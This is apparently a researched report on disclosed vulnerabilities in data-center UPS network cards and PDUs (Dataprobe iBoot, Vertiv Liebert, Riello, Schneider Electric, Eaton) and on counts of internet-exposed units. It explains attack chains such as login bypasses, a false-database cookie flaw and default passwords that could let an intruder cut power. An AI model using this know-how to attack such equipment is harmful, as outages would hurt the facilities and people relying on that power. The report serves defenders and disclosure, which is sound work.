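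The missing ownership check exposed every PDU connected to the cloud service, whereas a badly configured firewall exposes only one company. Dataprobe could correct the check for all customers at once on its central server, but closing the update page required each owner to install new firmware.

### From a cloud account to an outlet

In the full attack, the attacker would log in to the cloud service, request the temporary address of someone else's device and open that PDU's web pages through it. The attacker would then use the update page to put a program on the PDU. The program would signal the relay for one of the outlets to open, cutting power to whatever is plugged in.

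Claroty reports that Team82 could run its own code through the update page and use one user's cookie to retrieve the addresses of other devices. The company writes that it could "expose all the cloud-controlled iBoot-PDU devices", but it does not say how many it found or report taking over a stranger's PDU.

For the last step, Claroty uses a diagram to explain how signals from the PDU's electronics open and close the relays. It concludes that an attacker could shut down everything connected to the unit, but it reports no test in which a connected device lost power.

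An intruder's program could very likely switch the outlets, because it could use the same function that switches them for a legitimate user. An intruder on an APC management card has to pass instructions to a separate controller in the UPS, but nothing in Claroty's description suggests a comparable barrier inside the iBoot. The least certain part is how reliably the complete chain would have worked against customers' units, which had different firmware versions and firewall rules.

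Security researchers differ on what an intruder would do next. Claroty expects most to start by using the PDU as a foothold to attack the internal network. Jesse Chick, a researcher at the security company Trellix, said in IT Brew's *Data center products like power management systems can be ticking time bombs* (2023) that an attacker would probably be limited to turning off power or cooling, because PDUs are typically on a separate network segment from the servers that do a company's work. Chick added that this is "almost 100% dictated" by how administrators lay out the network.

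Both views are reasonable because they assume different networks. In a small office where everything shares one network, an attacker could well use the PDU to reach the computers. In a well-run data center, keeping the PDU on a separate network protects the data on the servers but not their power, since an attacker who controls the PDU can still switch off its outlets.

### Ten more flaws in 2023

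Two further sets of iBoot flaws came out in 2023, and they are easy to confuse. The original advisory, which the Australian response team AUSCERT reproduced in *ESB-2022.4663* (2022), covered seven flaws. CISA (2023) announced an updated version on May 4, 2023, that added five more. CISA credits all twelve to Uri Katz of Claroty.

Trellix's *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers*, published in August 2023, describes five other flaws, which Trellix also presented at the DEF CON security conference. The May update predates them, so an owner who used it as a checklist would miss all five. In the table, the flaws with 2022 numbers are Claroty's additions and those with 2023 numbers are Trellix's.

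| CVE | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-46658 | An ordinary login | A crash, possibly remote code execution | 6.5 |
| CVE-2022-46738 | SNMP access | The PDU's hardware address, and through it an administrator login | 7.2 |
| CVE-2022-47320 | Access to the protocol for finding and setting up units | Basic information and changes to the configuration | 8.1 |
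| CVE-2022-47311 | Access to Dataprobe's own control protocol | A connection that the PDU accepts without a real user account | 8.5 |
| CVE-2022-4945 | The ability to read a file on the PDU | The owner's cloud username and password | 6.5 |
| CVE-2023-3259 | Network access, with no login | Administrator rights, including control of power | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-3260 | A login | Remote code execution | 7.2 |
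| CVE-2023-3261 | Network access | A crash | 7.5 |
| CVE-2023-3262 | The ability to run commands on the PDU | Reading, changing or deleting database records | 6.7 |
| CVE-2023-3263 | Access to the interface that other programs use | A valid access token, and the state of relays and power | 7.5 |

Several of Claroty's additions concern passwords. In CVE-2022-46738, an attacker reads the PDU's MAC (hardware) address over SNMP and uses it to log in as administrator. This probably works because Dataprobe bases default passwords on that address. Dataprobe presents the practice as a safeguard, since every unit gets a different password. It is better than one default for all units, but other machines on the same local network can normally see the MAC address. Changing the default password should remove most of the risk.

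CVE-2022-4945 lets an attacker move from a PDU to the cloud, the reverse of the ownership flaw. The unit stored its owner's cloud username and password in plain text, so an intruder on one PDU could read them and log in to the owner's other devices, perhaps at other sites. Correcting the ownership check would not prevent this, because the attacker would be using the owner's valid credentials. The cloud service can now send one configuration to many units at once, which saves administrators work but would make a stolen account more useful to an attacker.

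CISA scored CVE-2022-47311 and CVE-2022-47320 on the assumption that the attacker already has a low-level login, even though it classifies both as authentication bypasses. For CVE-2022-46658, it scored only the crash that the flaw can cause, though it also warns of possible remote code execution.

#### The false database

Trellix calls the five iBoot flaws it reported critical, but only CVE-2023-3259 scores high enough for that label. The iBoot's web pages use a database to handle user sessions, and the PDU took that database's network address from a cookie that the visitor can edit. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-3259 Detail* (2023), an attacker could direct the PDU to a false database and then act with administrator rights.

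According to NIST's entry, the attacker could manipulate "power levels", which on this product presumably means switching outlets on and off, since a relay has no setting in between. The PDU has to reach the false database, so blocking its outgoing connections would hinder an attack from the internet. This would help less against an intruder who already had a machine on the same local network and could run the database there.

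Trellix writes that an attacker could chain the flaws to gain full access. For instance, CVE-2023-3259 provides the login needed to run a program through CVE-2023-3260. CVE-2023-3262, a database password that was the same in every unit, matters less because, according to NIST's *CVE-2023-3262 Detail*, the attacker must already be able to run commands on the PDU. CVE-2023-3263 lets an attacker get a valid token without proper credentials, but NIST's *CVE-2023-3263 Detail* mentions only reading the state of the relays and power, not changing it.

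An older Dataprobe product, the iBootBar, also had a cookie flaw, which CVELogic, a catalog of disclosed flaws, lists as CVE-2007-6760. Its 2007 firmware let a remote attacker use a cookie to bypass the login and power-cycle connected devices. The two errors may be unrelated in the code, but in both cases the product relied on data that the visitor controlled.

The flaws in the false-database group also show that a clean advisory can be limited evidence that a device is secure. Trellix found a new way to get administrator rights without logging in, and it worked on firmware that Dataprobe had released only months earlier to fix Claroty's findings.

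CyberScoop's *Data centers at risk due to flaws in power management software* says the flaws allowed Trellix's researchers to turn off the power for a company's server space. Trellix's own article says only that an attacker could cause such an outage, and names no affected company, so CyberScoop was probably describing a capability and not a real shutdown. Trellix also asserts that attackers could damage hardware by manipulating power management, but its article describes no experiment to support this.

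### Dataprobe's fixes and advice

Dataprobe's firmware versions end in what appears to be a date. Version 1.42.06162022 fixed the first seven flaws Claroty reported, and its number suggests that the fix was ready about three months before CISA's advisory. Version 1.43.03312023 fixed the five flaws added later. Version 1.44.08042023, which fixed Trellix's findings, came out about a week before the DEF CON talk.

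In its updated advisory, CISA names version 1.43 as the fix but still lists only versions before 1.42 as affected. An owner running 1.42 could wrongly conclude that the unit needs no update.

Claroty said that version 1.42 addressed all seven flaws, but Dataprobe's chief executive, David Weiss, described the first fixes as less complete. In The Record's *CISA, Claroty highlight severe vulnerabilities in popular power distribution unit product*, Weiss said that the company disputed nothing in the report. He said that some flaws had patches, others depended on customers configuring the unit properly and disabling features they did not need, and some were still under review. He did not say which flaws were in which group. Claroty did not explain how Dataprobe had corrected the missing ownership check, a flaw in the cloud server rather than the PDU.

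Dataprobe advises owners to disable SNMP, telnet and HTTP if they do not use them. Disabling SNMP blocks the attack route described in CVE-2022-46738. Disabling unencrypted HTTP would not protect against flaws in the web pages if the pages remained available over an encrypted connection.

CISA recommends keeping the devices off the internet, putting them behind firewalls, isolating them from business networks and using a virtual private network for remote access. This is sound advice against direct attacks, but in 2022 an owner could have followed the first two recommendations and still been exposed through the cloud service. Trellix addresses this by suggesting that owners also turn off cloud access. It recommends changing all passwords too, which makes sense because the product stored one of them as plain text.

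Dataprobe's product page for the eight-outlet iBoot-PDU lists 2.01.10072025 as the current firmware. To install it, an administrator logs in to the PDU locally and starts a download that takes about eight minutes. This presumably requires an outgoing internet connection, which a cautious owner may have blocked. Dataprobe also offers a local upgrade through its support staff.

None of these flaws has a public record of use in an attack. Trellix said in 2023 that it had found no malicious use of the five it disclosed. In April 2025, CISA listed exploitation of CVE-2022-3183 as "none" but judged that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control of the device (GCVE, 2022). CISA had judged attacks on the missing signature in Smart-UPS firmware hard to automate, so the iBoot flaw is more practical for attacking many targets at once.

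### Who buys the iBoot-PDU

Weiss told The Record that thousands of iBoot-PDUs had gone into service since 2016, for uses such as digital signs, telecommunications and remote site management. Dataprobe also supplies the technology to other manufacturers for their own products, so some owners may not know they have it. The Record reports that Dataprobe's remote management tools are also used in air traffic control and bitcoin kiosks. In such settings, sending a technician to restart a frozen machine is slow or expensive.

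According to eSecurity Planet's *Power Management Vulnerabilities Could Shut Down Data Centers*, Dataprobe's products are typically found in small and medium-sized data centers and in small businesses that run their own servers. Trellix's references to Amazon, Google and Microsoft concern management software such as CyberPower's, which Trellix examined in the same project, and are not evidence that those companies use iBoots.

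The iBoot PDU's electrical ratings make it an unlikely power source for AI accelerators. Dataprobe rates the eight-outlet model at up to 240 volts and a total of 10 or 20 amps, depending on the version, which gives a maximum of 4.8 kVA (20 A × 240 V). Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, can draw about 10 kW, so this iBoot could not supply even one at full load.

A large AI facility might still use an iBoot for smaller equipment, such as a router or a console server through which administrators reach other machines. Switching off its outlet would leave the accelerators powered but could disconnect them from the network or from their administrators. The optional second power cord feeds half of the outlets from a separate line, which helps if one supply fails, but an intruder who controlled the PDU could switch off both halves.

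## The login bypass in Vertiv's UPS network cards

After the iBoot-PDU, Team82 studied network cards for much larger equipment, the Liebert UPS units that Vertiv (formerly Emerson Network Power) sells to data centers and other critical sites. It found two flaws in the IS-UNITY and RDU101 cards, which connect these units to a network. CVE-2025-46412 lets an attacker use protected functions of the card's web server without logging in. CVE-2025-41426 is a memory error that might let an attacker run programs on the card.

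CISA first made the flaws public on May 20, 2025, in advisory ICSA-25-140-10, *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY*, which gave each flaw a sentence or two. The full account followed almost 13 months later, on June 9, 2026, the same date as Claroty's press release about the work, *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026).

### A word in the wrong place

The login bypass works because Vertiv's web server looks for a certain word anywhere in a request's address, when it should check where the word appears.

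An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a heating controller has a help page that anyone may open and a shutdown function that requires a login. The programmer writes two rules:

1. If the address contains the word "help", skip the login check.
2. If the address contains the word "shutdown", turn off the heating. Otherwise, if it contains "help", show the help page.

| Words in the address | Login check | What the controller does |
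|---|---|---|
| "help" | Skipped | Shows the help page |
| "shutdown" | Required | Turns off the heating |
| Both | Skipped | Turns off the heating |

Each rule works for the requests the programmer had in mind. The third request gets past the login check because of one word and reaches the shutdown function because of the other. If the second rule looked for "help" first, the same request would only open the help page, so swapping two lines of code can create or remove the flaw. A more reliable design would first match the whole address to one function and then check whether that function needs a login.

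Claroty found that bypassing the login on the Vertiv cards gave access to protected functions, including uploading a configuration and upgrading the card's firmware. The rest of the code had looked sound to the team, since it properly limited the names of uploaded files and had no password-recovery feature to abuse.

### From a Raspberry Pi to a second-hand card

Vertiv offers the firmware for download, so the team could start without a card. The RDU101 and IS-UNITY-DP cards both run Linux and mostly the same applications, but on different processors. The team analyzed the RDU101 firmware because the card's ARM processor is in the same family as the Raspberry Pi's, and bought an IS-UNITY-DP card to check the findings.

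The Raspberry Pi ran only part of the software. Vertiv's web server relies on a central program that does most of the card's internal work, and the team judged it would take too much effort to adapt this program to the Pi. Without it, the web pages came back empty, although the login check still worked. Tests on the Pi could therefore suggest that a request would get past the check, but they couldn't show what a complete card would do with it.

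The card normally draws its power from the UPS it is plugged into. The researchers had no UPS or wiring diagram, so they found the ground contact with a multimeter and guessed that a contact leading to a fuse was the supply. The RDU101's data sheet lists a supply of 7 to 12 volts and a maximum of 3.6 watts, and they assumed the IS-UNITY-DP was the same. They set a bench supply to 10 volts and limited the current to 0.36 amps (3.6 W ÷ 10 V). The card started, and its web page appeared.

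The default password did not work, presumably because a previous owner had changed it. This made for a better test, since the researchers did not know the card's password. They prepared a configuration file containing a new password and sent it without logging in, but the card refused it. When they sent the same file using the flaw, the card accepted it and let them log in with the new password. The refused attempt served as a control, so the result leaves little doubt that the bypass works on this card.

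Claroty describes no such test of the firmware upgrade function and does not say whether Vertiv signs its firmware. If the cards accept unsigned firmware, as APC's Smart-UPS units did before TLStorm, an attacker could replace a card's software using only the login bypass.

The evidence for the RDU101 is a little less direct, because the team identified the flaw by reading that card's code and the bench test used only the IS-UNITY-DP. But Claroty writes that the flaws were reproduced on the latest firmware of both cards, and Vertiv released fixes for both.

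### How much power an intruder could cut

Someone who logs in to the card can send the UPS a command to turn off its output, which Claroty warns could affect an entire data center. The test included no UPS and no load, so Claroty's statement that it could shut off connected devices is best read as describing what the control menu offers, not a demonstrated outage.

The number of machines affected would depend on the site. According to Claroty, one card can manage several UPS units, which makes a single break-in more serious. A large facility may have many cards, and servers with redundant power feeds would stay on unless the attacker cut both feeds.

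This attack requires less access than the earlier ones. An intruder has to reach the card's web page, which Vertiv turns on by default, but needs neither an account with the manufacturer nor a position between the UPS and a cloud server. If the card is on a closed management network, the intruder must get into that network first.

Changing the password would also lock out the owner. This could delay the response to an outage, but it could also reveal the intrusion the next time an administrator tried to log in. Claroty says it could have reset its card to factory settings, so an owner with physical access could presumably regain control that way.

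### The unchecked copy

When a program calls a function, it stores the function's temporary data in an area of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the return address, the location where the processor continues when the function ends.

CVE-2025-41426 is in code that copies three pieces of text into one block on the stack. Earlier code limits the length of two of them but not the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the block holds 200 characters and the two limited pieces take up 150, leaving room for 50. If the third piece is 300 characters long, the last 250 are written into neighboring memory and may overwrite the return address.

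Claroty published a debugger view showing that its team had gained control of the return address, which determines where the processor goes next. Many exploits begin this way. The attacker then has to send the processor to useful instructions, often by linking together fragments of the program's own code, and sometimes has to defeat protections that place the program at an unpredictable location in memory. Claroty notes that one of the other two pieces of text would be convenient for this work, but it shows no finished exploit and no program of its own running on the card. Because the two cards have different processors, an attacker would also need a separate exploit for each.

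Claroty writes in its summary that the flaw "enables remote code execution", but in its introduction mentions only "potentially code execution". SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* repeats the stronger claim, that an attacker who combines the flaws can run programs. This is plausible, but the published evidence supports only the more cautious wording. CISA also lists denial of service, which is easier to achieve because an overwritten return address will usually crash the program. A crash would probably interrupt monitoring but leave the power on, since the card is separate from the circuits that supply the load.

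CISA scored the memory error 9.8 as if exploiting it required no login. There is a practical case for this, because the advisory lists the same firmware versions as affected by both the memory error and the login bypass. But the score then describes the two flaws combined and overstates what the memory error allows by itself.

### The fix and the year before the details

CISA lists RDU101 versions up to 1.9.0.0 and IS-UNITY versions up to 8.4.1.0 as affected. Vertiv fixed the flaws in RDU101 1.9.1.2_0000001 and IS-UNITY 8.4.3.1_00160. Both updates were available when the advisory came out, so owners had more than a year to install them before Claroty explained the flaws.

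Claroty left the real code and the address it used out of its account, so readers cannot simply copy the attack. But anyone with Vertiv's old and new firmware could compare the two and look for what changed. A skilled attacker may therefore have been able to find the bypass long before June 2026.

CISA knew of no attacks using either flaw when it published the advisory. The next day it judged that attackers could automate the login bypass and gain total control of the card, according to GCVE (2025). That assessment is more than a year older than the full account and does not cover later events.

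In November 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System gave the bypass about a 0.6% chance of being exploited within 30 days, close to the middle of the range for all known flaws. The missing signature in Smart-UPS firmware scored roughly ten times higher, even though the Vertiv bypass is much easier to use. These forecasts are a poor basis for deciding which UPS to update first.

The title of Team82's conference talk referred to "AI Data Center Equipment", but Claroty does not identify any AI facility that uses these cards. CISA's advisory lists communications and energy as the sectors concerned. In its press release, Claroty urges data centers to buy the kind of protection it sells.

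### Other UPS and PDU flaws from 2025 and 2026

Several other manufacturers had comparable problems in the same two years. The table compares the most serious ones.

| Equipment | Made public | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riello NetMan 204 card | February 2025 | Access to the web page | UPS shutdown and other commands | None listed |
| Vertiv IS-UNITY and RDU101 cards | May 2025 | Access to the web page | Administrator login, possibly remote code execution | May 2025 |
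| Schneider Electric Galaxy VS, VL and VXL | May 2025 | Access to the SSH service | Remote code execution | September 2025 |
| Eaton Tripp Lite devices with PADM firmware | July 2026 | Access to the web page | Full control of the device's computer | None planned |
| Raritan, Legrand and Server Technology PDUs | July 2026 | A valid login | Ability to overwrite files | July 2026 |

#### Riello and Schneider Electric

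The Riello flaw gives the most direct control over power. The NetMan 204 does not require a login for its administrative pages or the commands behind them. NVD's *CVE-2025-71318 Detail* (2026) lists shutdown, reboot, a battery test and a switch to bypass among the commands available without a login. In bypass, the servers would keep running on mains power but might have no battery protection if the mains failed.

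CIRCL's *CVE-2025-71318 (GCVE-0-2025-71318)* (2026), a record from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, dates the disclosure to February 4, 2025 and links to a published exploit. The flaw did not receive a CVE number until June 5, 2026. For those 16 months, attackers had instructions for exploiting it, while an owner who tracked security problems by CVE number could have missed it. The record does not list a fixed version.

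Riello's newer NetMan 208 card had a different flaw. In versions before 1.12, an attacker could upload a file outside the intended folder and get the card to run it. *CVE-2025-68916* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a score of 9.1.

Schneider Electric's Galaxy units are UPS systems for the three-phase power that large buildings use, and the company markets them for data centers. Their flaw was in a component that many manufacturers share. The card in these units uses the SSH server from Erlang/OTP, a set of programming libraries. SSH lets people type commands on a remote machine over an encrypted connection, and an error in the server let anyone who could reach it run programs without logging in.

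CISA's *Schneider Electric Galaxy VS, Galaxy VL, Galaxy VXL (Update A)* (2025), which republishes Schneider Electric's notice, scores the flaw 10 and warns that it could affect monitoring and potentially UPS operation. The scoring differs from that of the Vertiv bypass only in counting effects beyond the vulnerable component. Neither CISA nor Schneider Electric describes a test in which someone changed the power output.

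Schneider Electric announced the flaw in May 2025 and made fixed firmware available in September. On June 9, CISA added the Erlang/OTP error to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to GCVE. The listing covers every product that contains the library and is not evidence of attacks on Galaxy units. Still, for three months owners had no update for a flaw that attackers were exploiting elsewhere. They could protect themselves by switching off SSH on the card or blocking access to it. When the new firmware came out, they had to contact Schneider Electric's customer care center to get it.

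#### Eaton's unpatched PDUs

ivision's *Three Steps To Unauthenticated Root on Eaton / Tripp Lite PowerAlert Device* reports an attack on a real rack PDU. The security firm ivision studied PowerAlert Device Manager (PADM), the firmware that Eaton's Tripp Lite LX series of PDUs, UPS units and sensors has in common.

The first of three flaws is an SQL injection, in which a database treats part of a visitor's input as an instruction. It gave the researchers a valid administrator session without a password. An administrator can control the power, create accounts and turn on the SSH service. Through SSH, the researchers then used the other two flaws to escape from a restricted menu and gain full control of the PDU's computer. Eaton had tried to contain such commands by running them under a limited account with access to only a few files, but the researchers bypassed both restrictions.

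These flaws score lower than Vertiv's, partly because Eaton counted the login that the later steps require. The administrator menu flaw, CVE-2026-22621, scores 8.3 in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-22621*, which assumes that an ordinary account is enough. However, NVD's *CVE-2026-22621 Detail* (2026) states that the attacker must be an administrator, and accounting for that would lower the score to 6.7. For Vertiv's memory error, CISA counted no login. Scores from different organizations are therefore hard to compare, even for similar chains of flaws.

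ivision reported the flaws on January 16, 2026. Eaton ended support for PADM on March 31 and published its advisory on July 28, without a patch. The advisory does not say which versions are affected. ivision tested version 15.5.7 and tells owners to assume that all 15.x versions have the flaws. It did not have a device with version 20.x, which Eaton has also stopped supporting.

Because no fix was coming, ivision left out the technical details and said it would publish them later. It recommends turning off the web and SSH services where possible, letting only a few trusted machines reach the devices, and eventually replacing them.

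#### Flaws with narrower conditions

On the day Eaton published its advisory, Raritan (2026) announced a critical flaw in its PDUs and related equipment, along with a fix. The software for copying files to and from these devices ran with full privileges and ignored the limits on the user's account. Someone with a restricted login could overwrite a configuration file and might gain control of the outlets that way, though Raritan does not describe such an attack. Server Tech's *SCP Privilege Escalation Issue* covers the same flaw in Server Technology's PDUs.

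An attacker needs a password to use this flaw, so the risk is greatest where many people have accounts or an intruder has stolen one. The new firmware is worth installing in any case. According to Raritan's *Xerus Firmware Release Notes* (2026), it also fixes two remotely exploitable flaws in the network software and a third that someone on the local network could exploit.

Eaton's Network-M3 card for UPS units did not properly check the server's identity during a firmware upgrade started from the command line, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22613 Detail*. An attacker would need a man-in-the-middle position, as with the SmartConnect flaws, and would probably have to wait for an administrator to start an upgrade. Eaton fixed the card, and had earlier fixed the same kind of weakness in its G4 rack PDUs, which NVD's *CVE-2025-48393* (2025) describes.

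ABB's WebPro card for PowerValue UPS units let an attacker get past the login by guessing repeatedly. CISA judged that a successful attack would give total control but be hard to automate, according to GCVE (2026).

Socomec also makes UPS equipment, but two recent disclosures about its products concern power monitors. Talos' *Socomec DIRIS Digiware M-70 Modbus TCP buffer overflow vulnerability* (2025) describes a way to disrupt one of them without a login. Zero Day Initiative's *Socomec DIRIS A-40 HTTP API Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a missing login check in another, which an attacker on a neighboring part of the network could exploit.

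The flaws in Socomec's NET VISION card, which controls a UPS, are older. IOActive (2024) found them in September 2022 and told the company nine months later. Socomec replied that a new version of the card fixed them, but IOActive did not have that version and could not check.

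## The 2022 US government warning and counts of exposed devices

An attacker can log in to an internet-connected UPS that still has its default password without exploiting a software flaw. On March 29, 2022, CISA and the Department of Energy warned that attackers were gaining access to a variety of internet-connected UPS units, "often through unchanged default usernames and passwords".

Manufacturers commonly ship every unit of a product with the same default password and print it in the manual. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys scan the internet and list the devices that respond. An attacker can search for a product's login page, look up the default password, and log in with the same control over the device as its owner.

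Cyble's *Data Centers facing The risk of cyberattacks* (2022), published two months before the warning, shows a Smart-UPS console on the internet that still used its factory password. Its menus included the usual power controls and an option to delete the event logs, so an owner might be left with an unexplained outage and no record of the login. Cyble, which sells threat intelligence, writes that its team changed no settings.

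### What the agencies advised

CISA told organizations to list all their UPS units "and similar systems" immediately and make sure that nobody could reach them from the internet. In the rare case where a management page had to stay online, the owner should put it behind a virtual private network (VPN), require multifactor authentication and use a long password. Every owner should also:

- replace any factory username and password
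- enforce a minimum password length
- turn on login timeouts or lockouts

Anyone who suspected a break-in should follow their incident response plan and report it to CISA.

Taking the login page off the internet is the most important step, because it keeps outsiders from reaching even units that still use the default password. A lockout, which blocks an account after several failed attempts, does not stop someone who enters the default password on the first try. Listing every UPS may be the hardest part, because the IT department may not be responsible for all of them.

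The agencies revised the notice on April 27. They added that industrial sites also depend on UPS units, with examples such as railway switch houses, heart monitors in critical care, ships' bilge pumps and electricity substations. The advice stayed essentially the same.

Neither version of the notice names the attackers, a manufacturer or a software flaw, and neither reports how many units the attackers entered or any harm they did. The agencies may have had good reasons to withhold details, but their notice is evidence only that intruders had gained access. The intruders might have been exploring, looking for a foothold in the network or preparing to cut the power.

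### Why the warning was not about TLStorm

Armis had published the TLStorm flaws three weeks before the CISA warning, and some accounts conflated the two, making claims that CISA had not made. Threatpost reported that attackers were also using vulnerabilities like TLStorm. SoS-VO's news digest, *CISA Warns of Attacks Against Internet-Connected UPS Devices*, said that CISA had reported attacks through several remote code execution flaws. When Armis (2022) announced TLStorm, it said that neither it nor Schneider Electric had any indication that the flaws had been exploited.

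The advice doesn't address the TLStorm flaws either, because fixing them required new firmware and CISA doesn't tell owners to install any. Taking the login page off the internet or choosing a stronger password would not have stopped the SmartConnect attack, because the UPS itself opens the connection to the cloud.

The word "often" allows for other methods, so the agencies may have known of some break-ins that used a software flaw. The publicity around TLStorm may also have influenced when they issued the warning. But they published nothing that connects the break-ins to TLStorm.

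### Joe Weiss's criticism

Joe Weiss, an engineer who consults on the security of industrial control systems, had asked for such guidance for years. In his blog post *CISA finally issues guidance on cyber issues with Uninterruptible Power Supplies (UPSs)*, published the day of the warning, Weiss (2022) called it welcome progress but said CISA still needed to address PDUs, process sensors and the insecure protocols that UPS units use (SNMP, Modbus and BACnet).

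He was largely right about PDUs. The phrase "similar systems" could include them, but an owner checking UPS units might not think to check the outlet strips in the racks. CISA published its advisory on the iBoot flaws six months later.

His point about protocols is stronger. A VPN keeps outsiders off the network and a new password protects the web page, but neither stops someone already on the network from sending commands over plain Modbus to a UPS that accepts them. A two-page notice on UPS units could reasonably leave out sensors, which belong to a wider argument about industrial equipment.

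#### The earlier incidents

Two weeks before the warning, Weiss had argued in Control Global's *Cyber vulnerable Uninterruptible Power Supplies (UPSs) have caused physical damage* (2022) that attacks on UPS units were a practical problem. He listed three incidents. One was the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, in which intruders interfered with UPS equipment. The evidence for the other two is much weaker.

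One is a power failure at an unnamed European data center in May 2017. The details match those in Weiss's earlier Control Global article, *Data centers have been damaged* (2018), which names the site as British Airways' Boadicea House. The failure grounded flights and stranded tens of thousands of passengers.

In 2018, Weiss reasoned that the fault must have started inside the data center, because the grid operators had recorded no disturbance. Someone had overridden the UPS, cutting all power, and a few minutes later the power came back on in an uncontrolled way. The UPS model could take a network card that could shut it down, so Weiss thought a hacker could have caused all of this.

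A person working on the equipment could also have caused the outage. Willie Walsh, who ran the airline's parent company, said that an electrical engineer had disconnected the UPS (Skift, 2017). According to DatacenterDynamics' *BA's boss admits human error caused outage*, Walsh said that reconnecting the power minutes later caused a surge that damaged the IT equipment. This explains the lack of a grid disturbance equally well without an intruder.

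DatacenterDynamics noted that the airline's account differed somewhat from a leaked internal email and did not explain why the backup arrangements had failed. British Airways commissioned an independent investigation but had not published the results by the time it sued CBRE, the company that managed its data centers, according to ch-aviation's *British Airways sues CBRE over IT meltdown*. Computer Weekly reported that the two companies later settled without admitting liability. A claim against the site's manager fits a mistake during electrical work better than a hack, though it doesn't prove there was a mistake.

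Weiss conceded in 2018 that nobody could establish whether the failure was a cyberattack. In his 2022 list, he omits that concession and blames a surge on the grid, which he had argued against in his earlier article. He writes in both versions that the batteries and generator ended up connected in series, so servers received 480 volts instead of 240. He gives no source for this, and power sources in a UPS system normally connect in parallel, where their voltages do not add together.

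The other weak case is the fire that destroyed OVH's SBG2 data center in Strasbourg in March 2021. Weiss blames the UPS and battery systems. He reasonably asks whether someone could have compromised them, but he offers no evidence that anyone could have. He was writing before BEA-RI, the French industrial accident investigator, published its *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022). According to DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*, the investigators traced the start of the fire to a power room but did not determine a definitive cause. They found high moisture readings near an inverter in the hour before the fire, which points to a physical fault.

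Weiss also writes that a search engine for connected devices showed more than 100,000 UPS units and PDUs at "critical facilities". He does not give the search terms or explain how he identified the facilities. He calls the number very conservative given APC's total sales, but sales figures do not show how many owners have put a UPS on the internet.

### Counts from internet scans

Censys' *Exposed Outlets* gives a much smaller but better-documented count of 2,617 networked power switches that anyone could reach over the internet in 2021. The researchers started with a shopping search for "IP Remote Power". They downloaded firmware and manuals from several manufacturers and looked for features that would identify each product, such as a built-in security certificate or a name on the login page. They then searched for those features among the devices that Censys could see online.

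Dataprobe made about 31% of the devices, or roughly 810 units. Censys also found 73 open remote-console ports on another manufacturer's devices. Of these, 50 gave control to anyone who connected, without a login, so changing a default password would not have helped the owners.

Censys called its search terms rudimentary, and its count could have missed any manufacturer that did not turn up in the shopping search. The count also could not include PDUs that were behind a firewall and used a cloud service. Uri Katz of Claroty told The Record that the true number was therefore probably much higher. However, the search included consumer products, so some of the switches may have controlled household equipment. Censys suspected that most owners had exposed their devices by accident, often through a router that forwarded outside traffic automatically. The count is now five years old and did not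 cover UPS units.

The newer scans described here track related equipment, but none gives a total for exposed UPS units or PDUs. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, Pedro Umbelino (2026) of the security company Bitsight reports about 180,000 internet addresses a month during 2025 that answered on any of 15 industrial protocols. One of the 15 belongs to apcupsd, a free program that runs on a server and manages an APC UPS. In Germany, the number of exposed apcupsd addresses rose by 109% during the year.

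These addresses lead to the server that monitors the UPS, not to the UPS itself. Other servers may rely on that server for the battery's status, so an attacker who impersonated it could make them shut down while the power was still on. Umbelino calls the number of German addresses modest but doesn't give it, and warns that changes in the count for a single protocol can come from scanning conditions as well as from real changes in use.

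*An Invisible Attack Surface*, by the security company TrendAI, reports a Shodan search that found 6,300 exposed control devices within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers. Most were for heating, ventilation and other building systems. Only 16 came from Vertiv or its Liebert brand, and some of those may be cooling units, since Liebert covers cooling equipment as well as UPS units and PDUs.

The location data cannot support TrendAI's argument that these 16 devices "strongly suggest" that data centers' own equipment is exposed. Shodan estimates a device's position from the records of its internet provider, which often registers a block of IP addresses to one point in a city. A device that appears next to a data center may therefore be across town. In TrendAI's results, 92% of the devices share 15 positions, all close to city centers.

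The same problem affects TrendAI's finding about newer data centers. Of those with permits since 2021, 13.1% had exposed devices nearby, compared with 4.9% of those from before 2010. TrendAI suggests that hurried construction for AI may be one reason. But the difference could also appear if newer data centers happen to be closer to the points where internet providers register their addresses. Adding up TrendAI's age groups shows that only 100 of the 1,063 data centers had any exposed device nearby.

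The wording of a search can change the count even more than the location data can. Adrian Cheek's *427 or 4 Devices?* (2026) compared two searches for Modbus devices in the UK. A search for everything that answered a Modbus request returned 427 results, while a search for only devices that identified themselves as certain Schneider products returned four. Both results were correct because Modbus devices do not have to identify themselves.

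Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, also discarded 45% of the British results across the protocols studied. Many were honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers) or other systems that did not belong in the count. Weiss's 100,000 may therefore be a genuine search result, but it is not a usable estimate without the search terms and some filtering for decoys.

### Claroty's count inside data centers

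Internet scans cannot show what share of all UPS units and PDUs is exposed, because they detect only the exposed ones. Claroty's *State of CPS Security* (July 2026) addresses this question with data from inside the network. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.) Claroty analyzed more than 750,000 devices in what it calls the world's biggest data center facilities.

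| | PDUs | UPS units | Power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 6,486 | 16,057 | 29,954 or 30,610 |
| Directly exposed to the internet | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| One hop away | 2,668 (41%) | Not given | 5,833 (19%) |
| Using insecure protocols | Not given | 86% | 82% |
| Running outdated firmware | Not given | 23% | 59% |
| With known exploited vulnerabilities | Not given | 101 | 833 |

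Direct exposure was rare, at about 0.2% of PDUs and 0.5% of UPS units. In this sample, owners of large data centers seem mostly to follow CISA's main advice. But a single exposed UPS could matter a great deal if it supplied a large load, and Claroty does not say what the 86 units power.

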